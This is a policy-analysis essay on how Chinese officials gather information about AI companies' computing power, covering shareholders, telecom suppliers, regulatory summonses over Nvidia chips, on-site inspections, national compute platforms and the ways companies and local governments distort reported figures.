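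The pension reserve also has no obvious reason to ask for more. Its job is to earn a return for future pensioners, and asking about network links between servers would not help much with that. Even if an analyst found out about the cluster, the reserve is not responsible for AI or data centres and could not send anyone to inspect one.

The fund manager is a better source, because a manager who talks to a founder every month may know when the company is running out of compute. Officials could invite the manager to a meeting, but they could do that whether or not the pension reserve had money in the fund.

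### The AI fund

The AI fund has better access because it holds its shares directly. Under Chinese company law, shareholders vote on capital increases, so the fund should have received formal notice of the October round before the registry changed. It could have read the proposal even though its 0.28% stake was too small to block the deal. The company might have mentioned chip prices when explaining why it was raising the money.

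The fund is also more likely to understand what it reads, because investing in AI companies requires staff who can tell a training cluster from an ordinary server room. Those staff have a professional reason to care whether DeepSeek buys Nvidia or Huawei chips, since the answer affects other companies in which the fund might invest. If they asked to see the books and gave a proper purpose, they could check management's account against the invoices. No other outside investor in DeepSeek is known to be able to do this.

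But the right would not cover chips that a High-Flyer company owned or rented. Demanding invoices from China's best-known AI founder would also be bold, especially for a fund that wants start-ups to keep accepting its money. No public record shows that the fund has asked for them.

There is no public evidence that the AI fund passes what it learns to MIIT or the NDRC, but its managers could pass on a concern by phone without leaving a trace. Of the investors in the start-ups, the fund is the most likely to get through the first three of the five steps, although its stake is one of the smallest.

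### A telecoms operator that is also a supplier

China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres as well as telephone networks. An industry source told Ye in June that DeepSeek still rented most of its compute, partly in Inner Mongolia, but did not name its suppliers. The registry does not show whether either operator is one of them. If one is, it may know much more about DeepSeek from renting it compute than from investing in it.

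How much the operator knew would depend on its contract with DeepSeek. If the operator supplied the servers, it would know the exact type and number of chips. If DeepSeek brought its own servers and rented only the space, the operator would know how many racks they filled and how much electricity they used, but would have to guess the type and number of chips.

Electricity use can also hint at what the chips are doing. If DeepSeek rented 8,000 chips that each drew 2 kilowatts, including cooling, they would use about 16 megawatts at full load. Steady use near that level for three months would suggest a training run, whereas use that rose every morning and fell at night would look more like a chatbot with Chinese customers. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a company can fill quiet hours with other work, and training runs stop when machines fail.

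The information would also have a much shorter route to an agency that could use it. MIIT regulates the telecoms operators and sent them its 2025 questionnaire. It could check the operator's figures against the equipment in the building.

Operators may be reluctant to report what they know, because one that volunteered a customer's training plans could lose the customer. China Mobile now also has about 8 billion yuan invested in DeepSeek, which gives it an extra reason to keep quiet about anything that might cause DeepSeek trouble, such as servers with smuggled chips. The investment may therefore make China Mobile a slightly worse informant than an operator with no shares, although a state-owned company would find it very hard to refuse a direct question from the ministry.

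DeepSeek may also soon rely less on rented data centres. In April and June it advertised for engineers to plan, build and run data centres, based in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. A person involved in the financing told Caijing that DeepSeek had begun building its own, though Ye could not confirm this with the company. If DeepSeek moves its training to its own data centres, an operator that had rented it space would see the racks empty and know only that the work had moved elsewhere.

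## Summonses, requests for figures and inspectors on site

A ministry that wants to know how many servers DeepSeek rents can call the company's managers to a meeting and ask, without going through China Mobile or any other shareholder. Managers have a strong reason to answer a regulator, though officials still have to decide whether to believe them. The answer also goes straight to officials who can use it, unlike most Party branch reports.

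### What a summons is

In April 2015 the CAC issued rules for summoning internet news services. According to Chinascope's *China Tightens Internet Censorship by Interviewing Internet Companies* (2015), officials have ten grounds for calling in a company's head or editor in chief, such as mishandling public complaints or being slow to deal with illegal material. They file a record of the meeting with the company's annual inspection records. A company that fails to correct the problem can face heavy fines, lose its licence or have to close. The rules are still valid, according to China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*, an entry in an online database of Chinese law.

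The Cybersecurity Law lets government departments summon firms well beyond the news sector. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 58, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a department at provincial level or above may summon a network operator's legal representative or the person in charge if it finds that the network poses "relatively significant security risks" or has had a security incident. The operator must then make the changes the department asks for. A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services on one, so the term covers every AI firm.

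Under both texts, officials tell the company to fix a fault they have already found. The CAC's 2022 draft enforcement procedures, which preceded its final rules of 2023, place the interview just before a penalty and require a transcript, according to DigiChina's *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments* (2022). An interview at that stage is a poor way for officials to learn anything new.

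Many published summonses follow this pattern. In March 2021 the CAC called in 11 companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, about deepfakes and about voice software that had not had a safety assessment (The Vibes, *China summons tech giants over internet security*, 2021). A month later the market regulator, together with the CAC and the tax authorities, met 34 internet companies and told them to report on internal investigations within a month (Asia Economy, *Chinese Government Tightens Regulations on Internet Companies*). That July MIIT gathered 25 companies and told them to find and correct their own faults (Kim, *China summons 25 big tech firms including Alibaba and Tencent*). Making companies investigate themselves saves the regulator a lot of work but lets them choose which problems to report.

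Regulators now use summonses routinely. Beijing's market regulator summoned 12 websites and apps that sell train tickets, including Baidu Maps and Tencent Maps, according to TechNode's *China tightens oversight of online ticket platforms, targets paid priority purchase claims* (2026). MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) describes how a city internet office summoned a company and told it to complete its algorithm registration by a deadline. A summons can therefore lead a firm to register formally. Sanya's office is below the provincial level that Article 58 requires, so it presumably relied on other rules.

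In September 2025 the CAC summoned ByteDance's news app Toutiao and Alibaba's browser company UCWeb over content and announced penalties for both, according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Regulator Summons ByteDance, Alibaba's Platforms Over Content Violations* (2025). The CAC summoned UCWeb publicly even though the state holds a golden share in the part of Alibaba that UCWeb belongs to. The CAC did not announce its meetings with companies over AI chips, and almost everything known about those meetings comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

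### The duty to answer

Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to cooperate with inspections that the CAC and other departments lawfully carry out. Article 30 requires them to give the police and state security agencies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crimes. The penalties are in Article 70, which is missing from CSET's translation but appears in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. An operator that refuses or obstructs an inspection, or refuses to help the police or state security, is first ordered to correct its behaviour. If it still refuses, or if the case is serious, it is fined between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. The maximum is two and a half times the price of a 200,000-yuan AI chip. Each manager directly responsible is also fined up to 100,000 yuan.

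Article 70 does not mention false answers, though officials could probably treat a lie as obstruction. The CAC's draft procedures do require people under investigation to answer truthfully.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 obliges them to cooperate when the police or state security lawfully collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. Article 19 of the 2023 rules on generative AI deals more directly with training. A provider under inspection must explain the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors the technical support they need.

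The article does not name chips, but an official could use the answers to estimate how much compute a finished model had needed. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's internal numbers, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all active at every step, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations. The official would learn this figure only after the training run, and would still not know which chips the company had used or where they were.

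The Cybersecurity Law also limits what officials may do with their findings. Article 32 allows departments to use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose, and Article 47 requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. Read strictly, these articles would stop the CAC from passing a chip count from a security review to the NDRC to help it plan power lines. Cory (2026), in testimony to an American congressional commission on China, has little confidence in such limits, and argues that China has deliberately combined very elaborate data rules with "the world's least constrained system for state access". This judgement is about data in general, and concerns what officials can demand rather than what they have collected.

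None of these duties clearly covers a question such as how many Nvidia chips a company would like to buy next year, which is about industrial planning rather than wrongdoing by the company. Companies answer mainly because the officials asking can delay a permit or recommend a subsidy. Cheng (2025) found that local governments bring AI firms into line with central policy through financial support more than through coercion. A company that relies on this support would be unwise to ignore an informal request, even if the law allowed it to.

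### The H20 meetings

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after American rules barred it from selling its better chips there in late 2023. Washington banned the H20 too in 2025, then reversed the ban that July. Within weeks, Chinese officials were questioning the companies that wanted to buy it.

The fullest account of these meetings is a Reuters report based on three people familiar with the matter, which Deccan Chronicle carried as *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*. The CAC and other agencies, which Reuters does not name, met Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller companies. Officials asked why the companies needed to buy from Nvidia when Chinese suppliers were available. One source said officials also worried that material Nvidia wanted its customers to submit for an American government review might contain client data.

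Accounts differ on whether officials also gave an order. Reuters' sources said the companies had not been told to stop buying. Bloomberg reported official notices that discouraged use of the H20, mainly for government and national security work. The Information reported that the CAC, at a meeting with more than a dozen companies, had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases. The reports may describe different meetings, or some of those present may have taken a strong hint as an order.

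The companies' answers are not public. Officials reportedly asked "why", which calls for reasons more than figures. A manager might have replied that Chinese chips were too slow for training, or that software the company had built over years would run only on Nvidia's. Officials already knew the company was training models. They might have learned from such an answer which Chinese products it thought were weakest, but they would not have learned how many chips it had.

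The material for the American review might have contained more, including each customer's planned use of the chips. In that case, Washington was about to receive in writing what Chinese officials were asking about in meetings. Chinese officials could have requested copies, although there is no report that they did.

Nvidia was another possible source, since it knew how many H20s it had sold and to which direct customers. The CAC summoned the company's representatives in July 2025, but the summons was reportedly about whether the chips had "backdoors" that could expose Chinese users' data.

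By November officials seem to have moved from asking questions to giving orders. Regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*, which relies on two ByteDance employees. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, but officials could have imposed the ban without knowing that.

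Officials would have needed more information to enforce another order from that month. Kaohoon International's *China Orders State-Funded Data Centers to Drop Foreign AI Chips* reports, citing two Reuters sources, that state-funded data centres less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on sites that were further along. Applying this rule requires knowing how much of each building is finished and which chips are already in it. Officials can question state-funded sites more easily than private ones, but a builder just below the 30% threshold has an obvious reason to overstate progress, since a higher figure would qualify the site for case-by-case review.

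### The H200 forecasts

In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow exports of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases* reports that the NDRC and MIIT held "emergency meetings" on 10 December. Earlier that week the two agencies had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to estimate how many H200s they would need, and promised guidance after reviewing the replies.

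This is the clearest reported case of ministries asking AI companies to estimate their demand for chips. It rests on The Information's unnamed sources, and the companies' estimates have not become public. MIIT's 2025 questionnaire covered chips in existing and planned data centres, so it could hardly have measured demand for an American chip that companies were not yet allowed to buy. If the account is right, the ministries could get that figure informally from three companies in a few days.

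Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent probably accounted for a large share of demand, but the reported list of companies leaves out the start-ups. Alibaba's estimate might have included demand from a start-up that planned to rent H200s from its cloud business, without naming the start-up.

### The meetings of 2026

In July 2026 officials discussed export restrictions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Officials were considering limits on moving training data abroad and on foreign downloads of the weights, the file of parameters that makes up a trained model. Reuters had reported earlier that month that officials had met major AI companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

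Officials could have learned something at those meetings about the laboratories' results, which an inventory of hardware would not show. A company that opposed the restrictions would want to explain how strong its next model was and how much foreign income it expected. But "unreleased models" may just have been a category in a draft rule. The press accounts do not show that any company described a particular model, and the proposals were still under review.

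The companies' capacity abroad became urgent in November, when Washington tightened its rules on renting Nvidia chips remotely. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Tencent might now spend up to half of its Nvidia purchase and rental budget with Chinese suppliers. One unnamed source said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba's planned overseas spending was larger. The report mentions no request from Beijing for these budgets, and none of the earlier meetings is known to have dealt with capacity abroad.

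Officials may have asked for this information without any journalist hearing about it. The companies also had a new reason to volunteer it. Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand, according to AsiaOne's sources, so a company that has lost its servers in Malaysia may want officials to help it get more chips from Huawei. Telling them exactly how many servers it had lost would strengthen its case.

Officials could also learn about AI firms' overseas work from applications for a new permit. Under rules from 2026, companies in sensitive industries need approval before sending technical staff to work abroad, according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper. If an AI company applied to send 20 data-centre engineers to Malaysia for three months, an official might ask what they planned to run there.

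### What a forecast reveals

A budget in yuan shows only roughly how much computing power a company can get. Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy 150,000 chips at 200,000 yuan each, but only about 12,600 of the much faster B300s at the prices from DeepSeek's fundraising. The number would also change if Tencent rented chips instead of buying them.

A forecast for the H200 gives both the product and the quantity. An H200 is about as fast as the chips in the training run described at the start. If a company asked for 30,000 and ran them for as long, they would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, 50% more than that run. The delivery date is also informative, because a company that needs the chips by March rather than June probably plans to start something large in spring.

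The forecast does not give the company's total compute, because it covers only what the company lacks. Counting everything in H200 equivalents:

H200s requested = chips needed − chips already held − other chips on order − capacity rented

Suppose a company needs 120,000 chips. It holds 50,000, has 20,000 Chinese chips on order and rents the equivalent of 20,000 in Malaysia, so it asks for 30,000 H200s. An MIIT official might know from the survey how many chips the company holds, and from the suppliers how many Chinese chips it has ordered. Adding those to the request gives 100,000, so the official would underestimate the company's needs by the 20,000 it rents in Malaysia.

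A second forecast could reveal the rental. If Washington cut off the Malaysian servers and the ministry asked again, an honest company would request 50,000. An official who knew that nothing else had changed could work out that it had been renting 20,000. In practice the company's plans and stocks would also have changed, but officials would easily notice a sudden jump in its request just after a foreign rule took effect.

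### Padding and trimming the number

The companies also know that officials may use their forecasts to divide up the chips. Suppose three companies need 60,000, 50,000 and 40,000 H200s, and officials will allow 100,000, shared in proportion to the requests. If all three are honest, the first company gets 40,000. If it doubles its request to 120,000 and the others don't, it gets about 57,000. The others have the same incentive. If all three double their requests, each gets the same share as if all had been honest, but the ministry believes that demand is 300,000 when it is 150,000.

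Chinese regulators were reportedly considering a rule that would have encouraged companies to overstate their planned purchases of Chinese chips. It would have capped a company's purchases from Nvidia according to the Chinese chips it had bought or planned to buy. If the cap were one for one, a company that wanted 40,000 H200s but expected to buy only 25,000 Chinese chips would be tempted to promise to buy 40,000. Officials might then get an accurate figure for Nvidia chips but a badly inflated one for Huawei's, because they could check past purchases with the suppliers but would find it much harder to disprove a promise about next year.

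A company might also request fewer chips than it needed. Four months before the H200 meetings, officials had pressed companies to explain why they were buying from Nvidia at all. A cautious company might have requested 20,000 chips when it needed 30,000, to show its commitment to Chinese suppliers, and planned to rent the rest abroad. The ministry would then overestimate from the company's forecast how fast Chinese chips were replacing Nvidia's.

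In December 2025 the companies had to submit their forecasts before they knew the rule, because officials promised guidance only after reviewing the replies. Each company had to guess whether a large request would get it more chips or draw more criticism. The forecasts could therefore have been too high or too low, and adding the three together would not reliably cancel out the errors.

Officials can check a company's forecast against the power available to it. If each H200 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 60,000 would draw 90 megawatts and 120,000 would draw 180. A company with space and power for only 100 megawatts could not use the larger number soon. MIIT already collects plans for new data centres, so it could make this comparison without sending inspectors. The check works much better against inflated forecasts than understated ones, because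 a company that asks for too few chips will appear to have spare capacity.

### From asking to looking

In spring 2025, before the H20 meetings, officials told leading technology companies that the government would take a more active part in overseeing AI data centres and chips, according to two people The Information describes as involved in the conversations. Officials wanted new data centres built in particular places that would give the authorities "greater visibility" into their operations. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences. The aim was to ensure the data centres were fully used, according to Newsquawk's *China tightens control over AI Data Centers, according to The Information* (2025).

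If the two sources are right, officials were dissatisfied with what they could see of the existing sites. The plan would help with new buildings inside China, but not with servers in South-East Asia.

Inspectors in a data centre can learn much that a manager might leave out. The CAC's draft procedures require at least two officers, who may bring in outside experts. Before opening a formal case, they can question people, inspect premises and collect evidence. Once a case is open, they can also register servers and hard disks as evidence and forbid anyone to move or destroy them, normally for up to seven working days while officials decide what to do. These powers are for investigating violations, so the CAC would need to suspect one before using them to count a data centre's chips.

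A small team of inspectors could count the servers in a cluster of 8,000 chips in a day, since there are usually only about 1,000. The company's own management software would list every chip with its type and serial number. Inspectors could also compare the serial numbers with customs papers to help expose smuggling.

The best evidence of what the chips have been doing is also on site. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and records when each job starts and stops. A training run on 8,000 chips would appear as one very large job, or as several in a row with short breaks after failures. A telecoms operator watching the electricity meter would have to guess at this, but an engineer with access to the scheduler could read it in an afternoon, provided the company had not altered or deleted the records.

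The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, long enough to cover a 90-day run that ended recently. The requirement covers how the network operates and any security incidents, so the logs need not include the scheduler's records. Inspectors would also see little of the company's plans unless they read its internal messages or questioned its researchers.

### Officials inside the companies

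The state has announced several schemes that put officials inside technology companies, though it devised all of them for other purposes. In August 2015 the Ministry of Public Security said it would set up network security offices inside major internet companies so that police could hear about online crime sooner. The announcement does not show how many offices the police later opened. An officer in such an office would work mostly with user accounts and messages and would have no reason to visit the server halls. But if one of these companies bought smuggled chips, that would be a matter for law enforcement, and an officer already in the building would be well placed to ask for the purchase records.

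In September 2019 Hangzhou said it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba and the carmaker Geely, to carry messages between the companies and the city and help with practical problems. Such an official can learn about compute incidentally. If a company complains that it has waited five months for a grid connection, the official will probably ask how much power it needs, and an answer of 100 megawatts would suggest a data centre rather than an office building. But these officials worked for the city, and Alibaba could build a data centre in Inner Mongolia without Hangzhou's help, so they might not learn about it this way.

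Didi's case was far more intrusive. On 16 July 2021 the CAC announced that it had moved into the ride-hailing company's offices together with the police, state security, and the authorities for natural resources, transport, tax and market regulation. A year later it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan. The published findings included about 12 million screenshots taken from users' phones and 107 million items of facial-recognition data. Inspectors with this level of access could certainly also have counted Didi's processors. If they had been inspecting an AI laboratory's compute, they could have taken the figures from the scheduler and the purchase records.

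The CAC's list did not include MIIT or the NDRC, the bodies with the most interest in chips. The review also took a year, by which time a chip count from the first week would have been badly out of date. A similar inspection of DeepSeek could interrupt the work that makes the company valuable to the state, and foreign governments would learn from it that something was wrong. Officials would probably accept those consequences if they suspected a serious crime, but they would be unlikely to do so just to find out whether the company had 40,000 chips or 50,000.

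The company visits of 2026 were much gentler, although ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls them a sweeping inspection. The AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an international body that the Chinese state founded, visited some of its members: Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and the security companies 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity. It studied how they identify and manage risks from training to public release, including safety evaluations and attempts by their own staff to make their models misbehave. ChinaTechNews is openly hostile to Chinese regulation and gives no evidence that the committee could compel anyone to answer.

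A safety evaluation can reveal an unreleased model, and a visitor might have learned something useful by asking how long training had taken. The published account mentions no questions about chips. Huawei would have been the best company to ask, since it sells Ascend chips to Tencent and ByteDance and knows how many each has ordered.

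## How information reaches, or fails to reach, the officials who need it

If Huawei had told those visitors how many chips ByteDance had ordered, the answer would have gone to a committee that studies AI safety, which had no obvious reason to pass it to MIIT. Information from the other informal channels can also fail to reach the officials who need it, because it often goes to an office that wanted something else from the company.

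### Where each channel ends

A Party branch's reports go to the Party's organisation and social work departments and stay inside the Party. Besides working with private firms, the central social work department coordinates the handling of public complaints and leads Party-building in national industry associations, according to China Development Brief's *New department to be responsible for Party-building work at NGOs*. Pieke (2024), in *Back to the Future*, describes the social work system as a way to tighten the Party's hold on society, mainly through supervision, discipline and punishment. Its officials would probably care more about a strike at a data centre than about how many chips it holds.

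Even a report that interested officials would travel slowly. It would pass from a subdistrict office through the district, the city and the province before it reached the centre. If each of those four handovers took three weeks, the report would arrive after 84 days, when a 90-day training run would be almost over.

Board papers go to the state investor and no further. The state director at ByteDance's unit can report to the CAC, whose fund is behind the stake, and the AI fund's managers can read what DeepSeek sends its shareholders. Neither the director nor the fund's managers are known to have a duty to send MIIT a summary.

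A regulator that summons companies gets information from them directly, but other regulators do not. The CAC and other agencies, which Reuters did not name, questioned companies about the H20. Four months later, the NDRC and MIIT collected the H200 forecasts. No agency is known to have received both sets of answers.

Local governments can learn things that never reach Beijing. Shanghai's economy commission lets suppliers of rented compute apply for subsidies on their customers' behalf through a city platform, so the city could see many start-ups' rentals in one place. In Zhejiang, provincial officials reportedly screen investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters not to recruit its staff, according to the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 history. Officials that close to a company probably hear a good deal about its plans. But they seem mainly concerned with keeping DeepSeek's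 secrets from leaking, which gives them a reason to leave those secrets out of a report to several ministries.

### Two national platforms

The national compute platforms come closest to bringing this information together. MIIT guides one, which all 31 provinces have joined. The National Data Administration, which works under the NDRC, has another, whose name still includes the word "trial" in Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

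Both agencies measure capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, the combined speed of 1,000 chips at the speed assumed at the start. MIIT put China's AI capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier (Guo, *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速*, 2026). The NDRC put it at over 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July (ServerNews, *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*, 2026).

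Growth explains most of the difference. At 177% a year, capacity grows by about 9% a month, which would take MIIT's figure to about 2,380 by the end of July. The remaining 3% gap is small for figures from two rival agencies, but it amounts to about 70,000 chips, enough that one company's smuggled chips could easily go unnoticed.

The National Data Administration's platform monitored 1,450 EFLOPS of computing power in August. If that figure was up to date, the platform covered about 59% of the NDRC's total.

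MIIT's records have not always given the NDRC the information it needs. In 2025 the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres, even though MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres by that June, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The NDRC wanted to stop wasteful construction, and a licence does not show whether a centre is being used. Four sources put utilisation at only 20% to 30%.

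The published descriptions of the two platforms do not mention tenants' training plans or the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. No body is publicly known to combine the platforms' data with Party reports, board papers, companies' forecasts and city subsidy files. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in the same 2023 reorganisation as the social work department, is senior enough to request all of this material, but it would first have to find out which offices held it.

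Officials may also have combined them in secret. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, spent 15 years working in several dozen archives, where he read documents that communist officials had written only for each other. He describes this work in CACR's interview *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023). If a few leaders in Beijing regularly receive a table of AI companies' chips, outsiders might not learn of it for decades.

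### What research on authoritarian states suggests

Dimitrov tested a theory that dictators cannot tell how much opposition they face, because people hide their opinions from them. He found that communist governments knew about this problem and worked very hard to get around it. They distrusted polls that showed 92% support. They valued complaints, because people who wanted housing or a job had a reason to describe their problems, and they worried when complaints became rare. One regional administrator in Bulgaria concluded from the small number of complaints that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it.

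Dimitrov studied public discontent, but a company's requests can be informative in much the same way. A company that asks MIIT for chips or a grid connection reveals a shortage. If it stops asking, the ministry may have solved the shortage, or the company may have started buying chips through a middleman or renting data center capacity in Malaysia.

Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats*, is more pessimistic because he studied figures that officials report about their own performance. Beijing judges provincial leaders partly by economic growth, and those leaders have some power over the people who calculate it. Wallace compared reported growth with growth in electricity use, which attracts much less attention, in 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. In years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor, reported growth was about one percentage point higher than electricity use and other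 economic factors would predict. This suggests that officials inflated the figures when careers were at stake, although Wallace could not tell whether the outgoing or incoming leader was responsible.

According to a leaked American cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, then Party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, did not trust growth figures and relied instead on electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. He trusted the freight figures because the railway charged by weight, and the loan figures because banks charged interest. By the same logic, a supplier's invoice is probably a better guide to a start-up's compute than a survey form, because the supplier charges for every chip.

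Such checks work best when nobody's career or licence depends on the figure. Compute used to be an obscure statistic, but that is changing. China's new five-year plan no longer mentions data centres but refers repeatedly to "computing power", which it links to the electricity system, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026). The NDRC also planned to reject new data centres that could not meet a minimum utilisation rate. If it applied the same test to existing ones, a half-empty data centre could pass by running pointless calculations. These would also raise its electricity use, so Li's method would not detect them.

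A ban can lead people to underreport. Around 2000, official figures understated China's coal use because the government was closing small mines over safety concerns. Smuggled Nvidia chips create a similar problem, since nobody can declare them without admitting they broke the rules.

Wallace has since argued that the central leadership chose to watch a few numbers and could have looked more closely when it wanted to. Leaders may have similar reasons not to look closely at smuggled chips. A ministry that officially knew about 10,000 of them would have to decide whether to take them from a company it wants to see succeed.

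### Cities, agencies and unqualified readers

Companies pad or trim their forecasts, and local governments can further distort what Beijing learns because they compete for AI companies. Liaoning, for example, aims to grow its AI industry to 100 billion yuan by 2027. If a city's best-known start-up depended on smuggled chips, telling Beijing would hurt the city's results.

Local governments mislead Beijing about money, though there is no public case of a city hiding a company's chips. Trivium China's *Cooking the books* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office found 21 provinces and municipalities had inflated their 2025 revenue by a combined 60 billion yuan. Caixin's *China Auditor Exposes Local Governments Faking Debt Cleanups* (2026) reports that the office also found some had disguised billions of yuan in hidden debt.

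These findings also show that Beijing can uncover deception when it sends auditors. But getting caught has not stopped local governments, since Trivium notes that the office has flagged the same problems for years. Because auditors follow public money, they could examine a city's compute subsidies much more easily than a private company's rental contracts in Malaysia.

Central agencies have their own reasons to withhold information from one another. The Carnegie Endowment describes fierce competition among them, in which an agency's rank affects its budget and its officials' careers. An agency that alone knows which chips Alibaba and Tencent plan to buy has an advantage in the next dispute over AI policy, and would lose it by sharing. This motive is an inference, because Carnegie documents rivalry over who writes the rules, not over chip data.

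Information can also reach the right agency but go unused because nobody there can judge it. Suppose a company tells MIIT that it will use 20,000 chips for 90 days to train a model that needs 10^26 operations. The chips would have to run at 64% of their top speed throughout. Large training runs more often achieve 30% to 50%, so an engineer would suspect that the company had more chips than it had declared, while an official without this background would file the plan without questioning it.

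MIIT can find engineers with the relevant knowledge at its affiliated think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The CAC has learned which information is useful from running its algorithm registry. A district social work office is very unlikely to have anyone with this knowledge.

### Industry alliances

An industry alliance could carry information to several agencies at once. In October 2017 a group of institutions led by the NDRC, MIIT, the CAC and the science ministry founded the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found 567 organisations on its membership list as of March 2020, of which 511 were companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei. State-owned companies and government bodies supplied nearly half of the vice-chairs. The alliance's ten working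 groups gathered members' views on subjects such as standards and regulation, and published papers on those subjects.

Small companies have financial reasons to join technology alliances and enter their competitions. The winner of one alliance's 2018 medical AI competition received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Hangzhou requires companies to join its local technology alliance before they can receive certain research subsidies. A company that wants this money has to describe its technology to the organisers, who may notice start-ups that no ministry has heard of.

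Companies can easily use a working group to tell officials about a problem they all share, such as a shortage of chips. They have reason not to mention the date of a training run, because competitors would hear it. China Mobile was one of the vice-chairs, so some members might also have been speaking in front of the company that rents them data-centre space. Officials would therefore learn much more from an alliance about the industry's general needs than about any one company's plans.

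Some alliances also help with Party-building. One in Guangzhou brokered agreements between its private and state-owned members to bring Party officials and committees into the private companies' governance. The agreements connect two informal channels, but they give the new committees no reason to count the companies' chips.

### The case that Beijing hears enough

Only about ten Chinese companies train very large models, so officials can talk to all of them. In July 2026, officials met several of these companies about export restrictions. Since DeepSeek's success, leaders have also invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings. A leader who wanted to know how many chips a company had could ask its founder without going through the ministries.

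The state can also call on experts who understand what companies tell it. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory train large models themselves, and senior academics advise the government. Expert knowledge has changed policy before. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars held discussions and published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the rules within three months. Officials learned of these objections quickly, but this was information the companies wanted them to have.

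Lying to Beijing is dangerous, as the punishments of Ant, Alibaba and Didi suggest. If a company stood to lose 20 billion yuan and had a 5% chance of getting caught, the lie would cost it 1 billion yuan on average. A founder might also lose the company. Few founders would take that risk to hide a few thousand chips from a minister who had asked about them directly.

These are good reasons to expect companies that officials already watch to answer direct questions honestly, but much weaker reasons to expect a company to volunteer information. Officials also have to know which companies to watch. In 2024, a list of the ten most important AI companies could easily have left out DeepSeek, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as small and unknown at the time.

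### An invented company with 45,000 chips

A company can truthfully give officials very different totals for the chips it uses, depending on what they ask. For example, a hypothetical company can use 45,000 equally fast chips. It bought 20,000 openly, got 10,000 smuggled ones through middlemen, and rents 15,000 in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. If officials asked only how many chips it had bought openly, a truthful answer could leave out the other 25,000.

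| Question | Truthful answer | Share of all its chips |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips have you bought from authorised suppliers? | 20,000 | 44% |
| How many chips are in your data centres in China? | 30,000 | 67% |
| How many chips can you use, including rented ones and those abroad? | 45,000 | 100% |

A company that answered 30,000 or 45,000 would be admitting to the smuggled chips, so it might lie. Officials would need to check its answer, and one way is to look at its electricity use. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 20,000 declared chips would draw 30 megawatts at full load, while all 30,000 in China would draw 45. A monthly average could miss the difference if the chips were often idle. The month's highest reading would be more revealing, and inspectors could also count the servers on site.

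The company's accounts offer another check, but only if two offices share information. Suppose the company paid 200,000 yuan each for 20,000 chips it bought openly and 300,000 yuan each for 10,000 smuggled ones, a total of 7 billion yuan. A state investor with access to the books would see the total but might not know how many chips MIIT had on file. MIIT would have a record of the 20,000 chips but not of what the company had spent. By combining the two figures, they could calculate an average price of 350,000 yuan per chip, 75% above the normal price, and ask why.

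An employee could also report the smuggled chips unprompted. The complaint might go to the Party's discipline inspectors, the police or a public complaints office. Any of these could investigate the smuggling, but they would have little reason to work out the company's total compute.

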